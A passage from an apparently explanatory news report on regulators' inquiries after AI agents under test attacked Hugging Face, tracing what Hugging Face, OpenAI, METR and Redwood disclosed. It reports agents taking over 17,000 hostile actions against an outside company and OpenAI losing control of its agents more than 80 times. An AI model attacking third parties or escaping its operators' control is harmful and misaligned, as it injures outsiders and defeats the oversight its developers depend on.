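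The Commission's case looks stronger for models that the companies also sell, because the duty to assess systemic risks already applies to those. These include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, though the companies were testing them without their usual safeguards. The Commission would have the most difficulty with the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it is not sold.

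### Where the facts came from

Hugging Face supplied the first fact, that an AI agent had attacked it, and most of what outsiders knew in July about how the attack unfolded. The figure of more than 17,000 separate actions comes from its logs. Hugging Face could not have known about the warnings inside OpenAI. The victims in Anthropic's case provided no information until Anthropic contacted them.

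OpenAI volunteered the most damaging facts, including the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue. It might have published less without outside pressure. Hugging Face had already described the attack, other states had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and journalists had found sources who knew its practices. OpenAI also decided what to include. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped it validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report, but their assignment did not include checking whether staff had followed the company's safety framework.

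The public has learned very little from regulators' use of their powers to compel disclosure. The only new fact California has published from its dealings with OpenAI is that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The complaint does not make clear whether OpenAI disclosed this in response to a subpoena. The EU may have learned more from its requests, but the replies are confidential.

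None of these sources shows whether OpenAI implemented its framework. To find out, an official would need the version of the framework in force on 27 June, the monitoring settings for the test that raised the alert, and the messages in which on-call staff decided to let the test continue. California says OpenAI has instead given the state redacted copies of messages to outsiders.
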